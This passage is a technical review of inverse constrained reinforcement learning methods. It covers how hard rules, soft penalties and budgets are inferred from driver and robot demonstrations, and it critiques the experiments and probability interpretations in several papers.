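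The inferred limit is the highest chance of crossing the line that any recorded driver accepted. If that was 10 per cent, adding one inattentive driver who accepted 30 per cent would raise the limit to 30 per cent for everybody. A crossing that results from bad luck does not change the limit. The limit also applies to each step separately, so a driver who takes a 10 per cent risk at 20 successive steps has an 88 per cent chance of crossing at least once.

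McPherson and colleagues tested the algorithm on 100 simulated trips across a grid, where each move had a 10 per cent chance of going in one of the seven other directions. The first five constraints it selected were real. The sixth was false and lay at the edge of the area the demonstrators had visited. The algorithm missed some real constraints farther out.

The test does little to show whether the method can measure risk tolerance, because McPherson and colleagues fixed the limit at 0.25 for both the true and the candidate state constraints. In the open part of the grid, a deliberate move into a cell succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and a slip in any particular direction happens about 1.4 per cent of the time. Any limit between those two figures would have distinguished deliberate moves from slips equally well.

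### From grids to motorways

McPherson and colleagues' computation grows with the cube of the number of states, so twice as many states take about eight times the work. Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, brought causal entropy to continuous states. They describe each step by a set of features φ, usually 64 numbers computed by a neural network, and look for a policy that solves

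$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R(\xi)+\beta H(\xi)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi(\xi)]\le\mathbb{E}_{D}[\phi(\xi)],$$

where H is the causal entropy and β is the temperature. In words, the learner should earn as much as possible without showing any feature more often than the demonstrators do. (Baert and colleagues print the inequality the other way round, but their update rule follows this version.) Each feature has a Lagrange multiplier, which rises while the learner shows the feature too often and falls when it shows it less often than the demonstrators. The multipliers times the features give the learned cost.

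Baert and colleagues set the budget to zero in every experiment and describe a zero budget as a hard constraint. In this formula, however, a zero budget still lets the learner match the demonstrators' own average. If the demonstrators use the shortcut on 5 per cent of trips, the learner may too.

The size of the learned cost is also a poor guide to how firm the rule is. At the temperature of 0.0001 that Baert and colleagues used for most tests, the learner hardly ever picks the worse of two options. The shortcut is worth 1 more than the detour, so a cost that starts at zero rises to just above 1 and stops there, because the learner no longer takes the shortcut. If the shortcut were later worth 12, a learner that kept the same cost would take it again, even if the demonstrators regarded it as closed.

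In their transfer tests, Baert and colleagues avoided this by training the new robots with a method that adjusts the weight on the cost during training, which enforces the rule again when the reward for breaking it changes. This is a sensible choice for safety, but it is the designer's choice, and the recordings don't show that the demonstrators would have done the same.

Baert and colleagues tested the effect of chance on a grid where the agent sometimes moved to a random neighbouring cell regardless of its action. As these random moves became more frequent, their method earned slightly less reward and broke the rule slightly more often, while Anwar and colleagues' method and a later one based on the same kind of entropy failed. In tests on five simulated robots at the best temperature, three had no violations, the swimmer had violations at 0.2 per cent of time steps, and a balancing pole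 had them at 11 per cent. At a tenth of the best temperature, the swimmer's rate rose to 33 per cent.

They also used recorded traffic on German motorways, with either a speed limit or a minimum distance to other cars as the hidden rule. Their method beat the others by a wide margin. No method removed all the violations, and neither did an expert trained on the true rule, because some cars were already breaking the rule when the recording began.

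### Learning a rule without breaking it

In all the methods with a learner in the loop, the learner has no rules to follow in the first round, so it heads for whatever the reward favours, including the closed street. The algorithm needs these trips because it lowers feasibility by comparing them with the demonstrations. This is harmless in a simulator but too dangerous for training a real car.

Quan, Xu and Liu (2024), in *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation*, work from a fixed set of recordings instead. Their method, ICSDICE, estimates patterns of behaviour that would earn more reward than the demonstrators did. If the demonstrators did as well as the rules allow, each such pattern must include something forbidden. Chou and colleagues used this argument in 2018 for single trips, and Quan and colleagues apply it to how often a policy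 visits each state and action. They also favour sparse constraints, so that the learned rule forbids no more than it needs to.

ICSDICE doesn't break the rules itself to learn them, but it still needs recordings of behaviour that may break them. The benchmark for simulated robots uses 50,000 expert steps and 200,000 steps from worse policies.

In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (October 2026) learn the constraint from expert demonstrations alone. Their method checks the demonstrations for signs that a constraint was limiting the demonstrator, and generates better hypothetical trajectories.

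### A multiplier above zero

The first part relies on the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which a solution to a constrained problem normally has to satisfy. Write the rule as c(s,a) ≤ 0, so that positive values are forbidden. At each time step there is a multiplier λₜ, with

$$c(s_t,a_t)\le 0,\qquad \lambda_t\ge 0,\qquad \lambda_t\,c(s_t,a_t)=0.$$

The remaining condition is that no small change can improve the reward once one has counted the multipliers and the physical limits on movement.

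If λₜ is above zero, then c must be exactly zero, so the demonstrator is at the boundary of what is allowed, and a slightly looser rule would let them get more reward. A multiplier of zero is less informative, because the demonstrator may be far from any boundary or may be touching one they don't want to cross.

Suppose a driver travels at exactly 100 km/h, and each extra km/h would be worth 0.2 to them. The multiplier is then 0.2. Either an absolute speed limit of 100 km/h or a fine of 0.3 for each km/h over it would explain this. A fine of 0.1 would not, because the driver would then speed. The multiplier is therefore only a lower bound on the penalty. To tell the ban from the fine of 0.3, one would have to watch the same driver when they are late and each extra km/h is worth 0.4.

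When the form of the rule is known, Zhang and colleagues train a model of the robot's movement on a single demonstration, then use the same demonstration to fit the rule's one unknown number together with the multipliers. The true wall position was −3 for both HalfCheetah and the Ant. For HalfCheetah, they estimated −2.98, while a version of ICSDICE with the same form of rule estimated −1.23. For the Ant, they estimated −2.05, probably because its demonstration satisfied the optimality conditions less well.

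When the form of c is unknown, Zhang and colleagues represent it with a neural network. They then calculate the multipliers from the network's output instead of solving for them, using a formula that gives 50 at any predicted boundary. These values help with training, but they don't measure how much the demonstrator lost by following the rule.

### Imagined trips

The second part of the method takes a stretch of 24 recorded steps, makes 64 versions with random changes to the actions, and uses the movement model to predict where each version would lead. It keeps the versions whose total predicted reward, including an estimate of the reward still available afterwards, is higher than that of the demonstrator's own actions. Training raises the average value of c along these predicted paths until it is clearly positive.

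Zhang and colleagues prove that such a trip must break the rule if the demonstrator was optimal and the predictions are exact. If the trip were permitted, the demonstrator could have earned more by following the imagined actions and then continuing in the best permitted way. In practice the predictions come from learned models, so the researchers checked the selected trips against the true rules. For every robot, at least 92 per cent of the trips contained a violation.

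The proof shows only that at least one step is forbidden, but training raises the average over all 24 steps. For the one-legged Hopper, about a quarter of the states on the selected trips were allowed, so the method can shift allowed states towards being classed as forbidden.

The table gives the number of violations in 1,000 steps for robots trained with each learned rule, averaged over ten runs.

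| Robot | The rule forbids | Quan and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | forward speed above 0.5 | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant | combined joint speed above 1 | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper | foot angle beyond 0.3 | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| HalfCheetah | position behind −3 | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker | forward speed above 1 | 170.1 | 74.3 |

The newer method has fewer violations in every row, but at 74 in 1,000 the rule is still often broken. The final robots learned to move using the 200,000 possibly unsafe steps, as the benchmark requires, so only the learning of the rule was free of unsafe data. In four two-dimensional mazes, Zhang and colleagues compared the predicted forbidden area with the true one. The overlap, as a share of the area covered by either, averaged 0.71 for the newer method and 0.43 for ICSDICE.

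They also trained the network with each part alone. For the Ant with the speed limit, 77 per cent of the steps in the mixed recordings were in fact allowed. The network classified none of the steps as allowed when trained only on imagined trips, 99 per cent when trained only on the KKT conditions, and 68 per cent when trained on both. Yet the network trained only on imagined trips was the best on average at ranking forbidden states above allowed ones. The network thus learns more from the recordings about which states are worse than about where the boundary lies, and the boundary depends partly on how heavily the designer weights each part. Zhang and colleagues list the need to adjust these weights for each environment as a limitation.

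The method also depends on an accurate reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a learned approximation, constraint violations in HalfCheetah rose from 54 to 134. They fell to 51 when the approximation also had to match how the true reward responds to small changes in state and action, but matching this requires knowing the true reward.

The assumption that demonstrators are perfectly optimal is even stronger, and it already caused problems for Chou and colleagues. When some drivers take a longer detour, their recordings count as evidence against the shorter one that other drivers used, and training settles on a compromise value. That value could look like a mild rule against the shorter detour, even though no rule applies to it.

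## From prohibitions to penalties and budgets, 2021 to 2023

The methods described so far are meant to find absolute rules, even where their mathematics describes penalties. Between 2021 and 2023, two groups tried to learn soft constraints instead, but they defined the term differently. In *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) infer a penalty that reduces the demonstrator's reward at each violation. Gaurav and colleagues infer a budget constraint, which limits the average cost over many trips. They point out that the penalties Glazier's group learns are not the soft constraints of a constrained Markov decision process. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the term as Gaurav's group does.

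### Learning the price of a violation

Glazier and colleagues start from the question of whether people always obey traffic rules or would break the speed limit in an emergency. Their method, Max Entropy Inverse Soft Constraint IRL (MESC-IRL), takes the nominal reward as known and subtracts a second reward, the *residual*, from it:

$$R^{C}(s,a,s')=R^{N}(s,a,s')-R^{R}(s,a,s'),\qquad R^{R}(s,a,s')=\omega\cdot\phi(s,a,s').$$

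Here φ lists the features of a step and ω holds one penalty for each feature. A 9-by-9 grid has 92 features: 81 cells, eight moves and three colours (blue, green and none). The penalty can depend on s′, the state where the step ends, so a driver incurs it even if the wind blows the car over a lane line. Such an accident in a demonstration only lowers the estimated penalty, whereas in Scobee and Sastry's method it rules out the constraint.

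The method looks for the penalties that make the recordings most probable under the maximum-entropy model. It adjusts them along the gradient

$$\nabla_{\omega}\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[\phi(\xi)]-\mathbb{E}_{D}[\phi(\xi)].$$

Glazier and colleagues adjust each feature's penalty as Baert and colleagues adjust their multipliers, raising or lowering it until the model predicts the feature as often as it occurs in the recordings. Baert and colleagues interpret the resulting numbers as the penalties needed to enforce constraints, while Glazier and colleagues interpret them as how much the demonstrator wants to avoid each violation. The update is compatible with either interpretation.

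Because the nominal reward stays fixed, the penalties are in the same units as the reward. If a straight move lowers the reward by 4, a penalty of 8 means that the demonstrator would make at most two extra straight moves to avoid a violation.

### One driver in a hundred

In the three-route example, suppose k of N drivers use the shortcut. The best-fitting penalty w is the one at which the model predicts exactly that share:

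$$w=\ln\frac{N-k}{k}+0.69.$$

The 0.69 is the amount by which the shortcut's reward of 10 exceeds ln(e⁹ + e⁸), the combined value of the two detours. The best-fitting penalty is 2.1 if 20 drivers in 100 use the shortcut, 3.6 if five do, and about 5.3 if one does. As before, the figures for routes and drivers are illustrative calculations.

If no driver takes a route, the best-fitting penalty on it is infinite. This is not strong evidence of a ban, because it means only that every finite penalty fits at least slightly worse. A hundred demonstrations that avoid the route are 3.8 times as likely under a hard constraint as under a penalty of 5. Favouring the ban over that penalty by 20 to 1 would take about 225 such demonstrations, and these would be only 1.02 times as likely under the ban as under a penalty of 10.

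One violation therefore moves the best estimate of the penalty from infinity to 5.3, whatever that driver's reasons were. The new estimate is also rough, since a penalty of 4 makes the same hundred trips only 3.6 times less likely than 5.3 does, and a penalty of 7 only 2.4 times less likely.

The algorithm has to stop eventually, so the penalty it returns is always finite, and stopping early has the same effect as it does with the feasibility network. If the shortcut's penalty starts at zero and is fitted to clean recordings with gradient steps of size 1, it reaches about 5.3 after 100 steps. This is the same as the best-fitting penalty when one driver in a hundred breaks the rule.

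### How a penalty becomes a "hard" constraint

Glazier and colleagues also wanted a probability that each feature is forbidden, partly so that they could compare their results with Scobee and Sastry's. They reason that a penalty is more likely to be a real constraint if it is large compared with the ordinary spread of rewards. Their formula is

$$\zeta=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w-\sigma)/\sigma}},\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_N^2+\sigma_C^2}{2}},$$

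where σ_N is the standard deviation of the nominal rewards and σ_C is the standard deviation after subtracting the learned penalties. A penalty equal to σ gets a ζ of 0.5. To turn this into a hard constraint, they choose a threshold and treat everything above it as forbidden. With a threshold of 0.6, "hard" means a penalty of at least 1.4σ, and with 0.7 it means at least 1.85σ.

I would hesitate to call ζ a probability, were this not the paper's own word for it.

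The number of recordings doesn't appear in the formula, so ten trips and ten thousand give the same ζ if they lead to the same penalties. A feature with no penalty gets a probability of 0.27, although Glazier and colleagues intended small penalties to have small probabilities.

The three routes show a further difficulty. The table takes the standard deviations over the three routes' rewards.

| Penalty on the shortcut | Drivers still using it | ζ |
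|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 0.27 |
| 1 | 42% | 0.62 |
| 2 | 21% | 0.88 |
| 5.3 | 1% | 0.94 |
| 50 | almost none | 0.89 |
| infinite | none | 0.88 |

With the threshold at 0.6, a rule that 42 per cent of drivers break would count as hard. Beyond a certain point, ζ also falls as the penalty grows, because a very large penalty widens the spread of rewards it is measured against. An absolute ban therefore gets the same score as a penalty that a fifth of drivers are willing to incur.

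For the same reason, a rule's score depends on the other rules. If a fifth of all steps on a grid carry a penalty of 50 and the nominal rewards hardly vary, σ is about 14, and a separate rule with a penalty of 15 gets a ζ of only about 0.5. Without the harsher rules, the same penalty would score much higher.

### Tests on a grid

Glazier and colleagues first tried MESC-IRL on Scobee and Sastry's grid, with hard constraints and no randomness. They drew ten sets of 100 demonstrations and compared thresholds, and 0.6 gave the best overall results. At 0.7 the method produced fewer false constraints but missed too many real ones, so its predictions matched the demonstrations less well.

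With the 0.6 threshold, MESC-IRL did about as well as Scobee and Sastry's method or better. The 2021 workshop version of *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* reports that it did better only when there were few demonstrations. Glazier and colleagues picked 0.6 by looking at results on the same grid, so someone with a new problem and unknown rules wouldn't know to use it.

They tested soft constraints on random grids, with and without a 10 per cent chance that a move fails and the agent moves at random. They counted a false positive when a feature had no real penalty but its ζ exceeded the correct value by more than a margin χ. False positives became rarer with more demonstrations. There were almost none with χ at 0.2, but that was the most lenient of the four margins they tried, and a larger margin can only reduce the count.

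The workshop version also reports false negatives, meaning real constraints whose ζ was too low. Their rate stayed at about 8 to 10 per cent however many demonstrations the method received. The 2022 version omits them on the grounds that demonstrations contain little information about cells that no reasonable route would cross. This is true, and it is also why Scobee and Sastry's algorithm missed the diagonal move. But without the false negatives, readers can learn little from the later results about how many real constraints the method finds.

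The bigger problem is that these tests hardly involve soft rules. One illustration in the paper shows rules with different penalties, but in every experiment each violation carries a penalty of 50. The penalty is 4 for a straight move and about 5.7 for a diagonal one, and reaching the goal earns 10. Crossing the whole grid from corner to corner takes eight diagonal moves, for a total penalty of about 45, which is less than that for one violation. An agent that weighs these penalties will almost never break a rule on purpose, so the demonstrations look much as they would if violations were forbidden.

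The tests therefore don't show whether MESC-IRL can distinguish a mild rule from a severe one, and the error measure might not detect a failure. In the three-route example, a method that estimated a penalty of 2 when the true one was 50 would be off by only 0.009 in ζ, which is within even the strictest margin of 0.01. A better test would give some rules a penalty of 5 and others 50, and compare the learned penalties with those figures directly.

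Glazier and colleagues also tested whether penalties learned on one grid carry over to another. They learned penalties from 50 demonstrations, then changed the start, the goal, the coloured cells and the forbidden cells. Using 50 demonstrations from the new grid, they ran the method both from the old penalties and from scratch. Over 50 repetitions, starting from the old penalties gave higher average reward, a closer match to the demonstrations and faster convergence.

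This is a real advantage of attaching penalties to features, since a penalty on blue cells is still useful when the blue cells move, whereas a penalty on one particular cell isn't. The comparison is a little uneven because one learner had 100 demonstrations and the other had 50. The negative reward for each move and the reward for the goal also stayed the same, so the test doesn't show whether the learned trade-off between rules and rewards would still work if the rewards changed.

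### Trade-offs without people

The same group wanted machines to trade off rules against goals the way a person would. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) combines a policy that pursues the goal and ignores the rules with one that takes the learned penalties into account. It compares three ways of combining them: a greedy choice, a weighted average, and multi-alternative decision field theory, a psychological model.

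In this theory, a person attends to one attribute of the options at a time and switches between attributes at random. A driver might think about speed for a moment, then about the rule, then about speed again. At each moment, the preference for each route rises or falls depending on how that route compares with the others on the current attribute. Preference for one route also lowers preference for similar routes. The driver chooses when time runs out or when one preference reaches a threshold.

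In *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation*, Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2022) explain that the theory reproduces several habits psychologists have observed in people, including the compromise effect, a tendency to favour an option between two extremes. The maximum-entropy model can't reproduce this effect, because under it the detour attracts 2.7 times as many drivers as the longer detour whether or not the shortcut is open. If opening the shortcut raised this ratio among real drivers, MESC-IRL would fit the change by putting a penalty on the longer detour.

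There is a good reason to bring in psychology, but the experiments didn't involve any people. In the 2021 work, which used 100 random grids, the reference trajectories came from the best policy for the true penalties, and the paper leaves experiments with people to future work. Ganapini and colleagues compared their system with "human-like" trajectories, but these came from decision field theory, which was also one of the system's own components. A close match therefore shows that the system often behaves like that component, but doesn't show that either behaves like a person.

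*Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) took much the same approach. It still used a penalty of 50 for a violation and 4 for a move, and it inferred human-like traits, such as taking more care when the stakes are high, from simulated runs. Raising a risk-aversion setting from 0 to 1 reduced the average number of violations per trip from 1.75 to 0.94. The setting is a useful control for designers, but its value was not determined from recordings of people.

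### Staying within a budget on average

A penalty of 5.3 and a budget of one trip in a hundred predict the same use of the shortcut, so only a change in the shortcut's value would distinguish them. Gaurav and colleagues assume the demonstrator has a budget ε, which they fix in advance. They write the demonstrator's problem as the constrained Markov decision process described at the start, with a known reward r and an unknown cost c.

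Their method alternates between two steps. Write J_r(π) and J_c(π) for the expected total reward and cost of a policy π, and π_E for the demonstrator's policy. The first step solves the constrained problem with the current cost function and adds the resulting policy to a collection Π. The second step changes the cost function so that even the cheapest policy in the collection becomes as expensive as possible, while the demonstrator's policy stays within the budget:

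$$c^{*}=\arg\max_{c}\ \min_{\pi\in\Pi}J_c(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_E)\le\varepsilon.$$

Suppose all the recorded drivers take the detour. The first step finds the shortcut because no route has a cost yet. The second step raises the shortcut's cost above the budget while keeping the detour's cost within it. If the next search can choose only a single route, it finds the detour and the procedure can stop.

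Gaurav and colleagues prove that the procedure ends with a policy that produces the same trajectories as the demonstrator's, assuming that rewards are never negative, that there are finitely many policies, and that no other policy has the same expected reward as the demonstrator's. The second assumption is reasonable on a computer, where numbers have finite precision. The third is more restrictive. It fails in the three-route example as soon as drivers can randomise, because a driver who splits their trips equally between the shortcut and the longer detour earns 9 on average, the same as one who always takes the detour.

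The proof works by contradiction. The demonstrator's policy is always within the budget, so each policy the search finds must earn at least as much. If the procedure stopped at a policy other than the demonstrator's, every policy in the collection would therefore earn strictly more than the demonstrator. Now consider a cost proportional to the reward:

$$\hat c(s,a)=\frac{\varepsilon}{J_r(\pi_E)}\,r(s,a).$$

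Under this cost, the demonstrator uses the whole budget, and every policy in the collection exceeds it. The second step would have found a cost at least this good, so the last policy couldn't have been within the budget after all.

The theorem guarantees that the learner will copy the demonstrator under the same conditions, but a wrong rule can be enough for that. The cost in the proof amounts to the rule "earn no more than the demonstrator did". With drivers who always take the detour, that means earning no more than 9, which excludes the shortcut and gives the right behaviour on these three routes. But if the city then opened a legal road worth 9.5, a car that had learned this rule would not use it.

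Later work has kept the expected-cost budget. *ILCL* (2025) uses it for temporal-logic rules about the order of events, assigning a positive cost to any trajectory that breaks the formula at any time. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) train a policy that balances caution against making high-reward trajectories more likely, even those that may include unsafe steps.

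### What the practical version gives up

The version that Gaurav and colleagues ran differs from the one in the theorem in two ways. It uses recorded trajectories in place of the demonstrator's policy, which is unknown, and it raises the average cost of a mixture of the collected policies instead of the lowest cost among them. The second change makes the computation much easier but loses the theorem's guarantee. For example, if two policies have costs of 4 and 0, their average of 2 may exceed the budget even though the second policy is within it.

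Another difficulty arises as the learner's trips come to resemble the demonstrator's, because the algorithm then both raises and lowers the cost of the same states. Gaurav and colleagues trained a second network to recognise steps like the demonstrator's, and they gave less weight to trips made up mostly of such steps. They found that this helped only slightly.

They argue that fixing the budget in advance loses nothing, since multiplying the cost and the budget by the same number leaves the rule unchanged. That is correct if costs can take any value, but their network's outputs lie between 0 and 1. For the grids, they set the budget at 0.99 to exclude any cell with a cost of 1. This works for a learner that either always or never enters such a cell. But if the shortcut has a cost of 1 and the detour has none, a learner that randomises can take the shortcut on 99 per cent of trips. To rule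 out the shortcut completely, the algorithm would also have to raise the cost of the detour to 0.99.

When Gaurav and colleagues raised the budget to 2.99 and 5.99 in the grid experiments, the network gave high costs to more cells and the error grew. In the main simulated tests, they made sure the demonstrations stayed within the budget they gave the learner. The method therefore had to find where the costs were, but not how much violation the demonstrator would tolerate.

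### Errors in simulation

Gaurav and colleagues compared their method with the two that Anwar and colleagues had tested, the feasibility network and the method adapted from imitation learning. The table gives the mean squared difference between the learned and true costs, averaged over five runs. Since the true cost is either 0 or 1, a network that always output 0.5 would score 0.25.

| Test | Imitation method | Feasibility network | Gaurav and colleagues |
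|---|---|---|---|
| Grid A | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Grid B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Balancing pole, keep to the right | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Balancing pole, keep to the middle | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Ant | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

Gaurav et al.'s method has the lowest error in every row. Half of the feasibility network's scores are worse than a constant prediction of 0.5 would get, which suggests that the network was poorly tuned for these tasks. Gaurav and colleagues mostly kept its original settings and acknowledge that it may need more careful tuning. They also moved the wall for the two robots from −3 to −1, which made the task harder.

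The budgets gave Gaurav and colleagues' method a further advantage. In the two pole-balancing tests, the cart may start in the forbidden region and need time to leave it. They gave their own learner budgets of 50 and 30 in these tests but ran the feasibility network with a budget of zero, which no policy can meet if it starts in the forbidden region. That supports their argument that hard constraints are unsuitable for such tasks, but the unequal budgets make the size of the improvement hard to interpret, so the grid results are a fairer comparison.

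Good imitation doesn't show that a method has learned the right rule. On HalfCheetah, the feasibility network's error on the rule was seven times as large as that of Gaurav and colleagues' method, yet the network's robot spent its time in places more like the demonstrator's. The scores for behaviour varied widely between runs, so that ranking is uncertain.

Gaurav and colleagues also tested a version of Grid A in which agents sometimes slipped. With a 10 per cent chance of slipping, the error fell from 0.08 to 0.02, because the agents visited more of the grid and the algorithm learned to avoid more of it. At 50 per cent, the error rose back to 0.08. The learner's behaviour matched the demonstrations less well as slipping became more frequent.

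### Gaps between cars

In the first of two tests on real driving, Gaurav and colleagues used about 100 trajectories from one stretch of German motorway to look for a rule relating a car's speed to its distance from the car in front. All three methods produced a minimum gap that grew with speed. At 72 km/h, all three gave a minimum of roughly 60 to 80 metres between the centres of the cars, or three to four seconds of travel. At 144 km/h, Gaurav and colleagues' own method gave 125 to 150 metres, still three to four seconds, while the other two gave 160 to 180 metres.

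The true rule is unknown, so we can't measure the error in the inferred one. Gaurav and colleagues prefer their own result because it assigns high costs to fewer of the situations that drivers were actually in. This requirement is sensible, but their algorithm enforces it directly by keeping the average cost of the recordings within the budget, here 0.1. Meeting it is therefore weak evidence that the drivers had such a rule. The drivers' own limits may also have differed, and we can't tell from a single cost function whether everybody keeps the inferred gap or it is a compromise between cautious and impatient drivers.

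The second test used about 1,000 lane changes with no other vehicles nearby. The method inferred that a car far from its target lane shouldn't move away from it, but that a car within about 2.5 metres may move in either direction. The two other methods did not find a satisfactory rule. The inferred rule is plausible, but drivers might never steer away from their target lane even without a rule against it, because doing so is a poor way to reach the lane.

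## Bayesian methods and what a probability of being forbidden means, 2020 to 2024

Three sets of forbidden cells fit the demonstrations on the 5-by-5 grid that Chou, Berenson and Ozay used in 2018. The sets differ only in whether the first of two cells is forbidden, the second, or both. If a program returns only the set in which just the first is forbidden, a robot may drive through the second, which is forbidden in the other two sets, and nothing in the output will show that the choice of set was arbitrary.

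Bayesian methods keep all the candidate rules and give each one a probability. They start with a *prior*, the probability of each rule before seeing the recordings. They multiply it by the probability of the recordings under that rule, then rescale the results to add up to 1, which gives the *posterior*. If the three sets on the grid start out equally probable and fit the recordings equally well, each ends with a probability of one third, and each disputed cell has a two thirds probability of being forbidden. A cautious robot can then avoid both cells, or its designer can ask for a demonstration that would show which set is correct.

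Scobee and Sastry in effect used the same arithmetic with a uniform prior, but kept only the most probable set. Even that set can have a low probability, as all three sets do here.

### Obstacles of uncertain size

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, describe an obstacle by a few numbers, such as the positions of the sides of a box. An obstacle is consistent with a demonstration if the recorded path stays outside it and satisfies the KKT conditions, so that no small permitted change would lower the path's cost. Their algorithm finds the largest block of values in which every combination gives a consistent obstacle, sets that block aside and repeats the search until no consistent values remain. They prove that this finds every consistent obstacle in a finite number of rounds if the obstacles are made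 of boxes.

Every consistent obstacle gets the same likelihood, and every other obstacle gets zero. The posterior is therefore the prior with the inconsistent obstacles removed. A thousand copies of one demonstration give the same posterior as a single copy, whereas under the maximum-entropy model each copy adds evidence. The method would also infer nothing from the three routes if they are separate roads, because no small change turns the detour into the shortcut. A driver on the detour therefore satisfies the conditions whether or not the shortcut is closed.

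Their earlier planner used only space that every consistent obstacle leaves free. That space can be tiny or disconnected, so the robot may have no path to its goal. The 2020 planner accepts some risk and solves

$$\min_{\xi}\ \text{cost}(\xi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr(\xi\ \text{is safe})\ge 1-\varepsilon,$$

where the probability comes from the posterior. When the aim is to break as few constraints as possible, the planner looks for the smallest ε that still leaves a path to the goal. When the aim is to keep the expected cost low, it minimises the cost divided by the probability of safety. Suppose a 10-minute road is open with a probability of 60 per cent and a 15-minute road is certainly open. The ratios are 16.7 and 15, so the planner takes the longer road. If the probability rises to 80 per cent, the first ratio falls to 12.5 and the planner takes the shorter one. The robot also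 replans as it goes. If it bumps into something, it discards every candidate obstacle that doesn't include the point of contact.

In one test, after a single demonstration, a quadrotor had to carry a payload of unknown weight past an obstacle of unknown size, with too few time steps to both avoid every possible obstacle and stay within every possible control limit. Chou, Ozay and Berenson's planner averaged 0.54 violations. A planner that sampled possible constraints and enforced as many as it could averaged 1.30, and one that avoided only what was certainly forbidden averaged 9.10. In a maze with five obstacles, their planner reached the goal at an average cost of 1.28, compared with 6.29 for the earlier planner that took no risks. In both tests, the researchers drew the true constraints from the posterior, so the robot's beliefs were correct by construction, and a badly chosen prior would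 make the results worse.

In a third test, the list of candidates did not include the true constraint. A robot arm had learned from two demonstrations that a shelf was in its way, and it modelled the shelf as one box. While swinging around the shelf, it hit a second, unknown box. No single box could explain both the demonstrations and the collision, so every candidate had a probability of zero. The program then allowed two boxes and restarted the inference. The mistake was detectable only because all the old candidates failed. If one of them had fitted by accident, the posterior would have given it a probability of 1.

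All of these obstacles are hard constraints by assumption, and the probabilities concern only their locations. A planner with ε at 0.05 allows a 5 per cent chance of hitting a wall because the wall's exact location is uncertain. The wall is still a hard constraint, although the robot may behave as it would with a soft one.

### Sampling rules together with a penalty

Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, brought the posterior to the decision processes that Scobee and Sastry had studied. Their method, Bayesian Inverse Constraint Reinforcement Learning (BICRL), has two unknowns. One is a list C that marks each state as constrained or not, and the other is a penalty w. It scores a candidate pair by the probability of each recorded choice:

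$$P(D\mid C,w)=\prod_{(s,a)\in D}e^{\,Q_{C,w}(s,a)-V_{C,w}(s)}.$$

Q and V are the action and state values from the causal-entropy model, recalculated with the penalty included. The probabilities of chance events are the same under every rule, so they cancel in comparisons between rules.

Scobee and Sastry's formula needs whole trajectories, but this one needs only state-action pairs. A camera that records which way each car turns at one junction therefore provides usable data, even if it doesn't record where the trips began. One still has to know the cars' destinations, because Q includes future reward.

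A grid of 81 cells has about 2.4 × 10²⁴ possible constraint lists, too many to score one by one. BICRL instead uses *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, which wanders among the candidates and spends more time on the probable ones. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, write out such a loop for a later method that learns from rankings of demonstrations. With BICRL's likelihood and a flat prior, it runs as follows:

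1. Start with a random list and a random penalty.
2. Propose one change, which either flips the mark on one state or adds a small random amount to the penalty.
3. Calculate how drivers would behave under the proposal, and how probable that makes the recordings.
4. Accept the proposal if the recordings become more probable. If they become less probable, accept it with a probability equal to the new figure divided by the old one.
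5. Write down the current list and penalty, and return to step 2.

After many rounds, the share of entries in which a state is marked approximates the posterior probability that the state is constrained. Suppose the current entry puts a penalty of 5 on the shortcut and the recordings contain 100 drivers who avoided it. Raising the penalty to 6 makes the recordings 2.3 times as likely, so the loop always accepts the change. Lowering it to 4 makes them about a ninth as likely, so the loop accepts about one such proposal in nine. These and the later figures for routes and drivers are again illustrative calculations. If the loop never accepted a less likely proposal, it would settle on one good answer and the entries would not represent the alternatives.

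Liu and colleagues describe summarising the entries by either the single most probable combination or the average. Suppose exactly one of the bridge and the lane on the shortcut is closed, and each is equally likely to be the closed one. The most probable combination would then include only one of them, chosen arbitrarily. The average gives each a value of 0.5, which reflects the uncertainty better but omits the fact that one of them must be closed. Treating the two values as independent gives a 75 per cent chance that a trip over both breaks a rule, when the chance is 100 per cent. A planner should therefore test its routes against the sampled lists.

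### Imperfect drivers and large maps

BICRL can also learn from imperfect demonstrations, because its penalty is finite. If one driver in a hundred uses the shortcut, the loop will settle around the best-fitting penalty of 5.3 and still mark the shortcut in practically every entry. (Liu and colleagues write the penalty as a multiple of the logarithm of a 0-or-1 indicator. That is minus infinity for any forbidden step, whatever the multiple, and would exclude this driver altogether. Only a finite penalty gives the second unknown something to do.)

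The penalty is the same for every marked state, even if drivers mildly dislike gravel but dread a cliff edge. Papadimitriou and Brown designed their later method partly to remove this limitation.

Step 3 takes a lot of computation because each proposal requires recalculating how drivers would behave. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown therefore propose a hierarchical version that infers constraints separately in parts of the map and then combines them. Dividing 81 cells into nine blocks of nine leaves 512 possible lists for each block, or 4,608 in all. But if the bridge lies in one block and the lane in another, separate inference can miss that at least one of them is closed, because that fact depends on both blocks.

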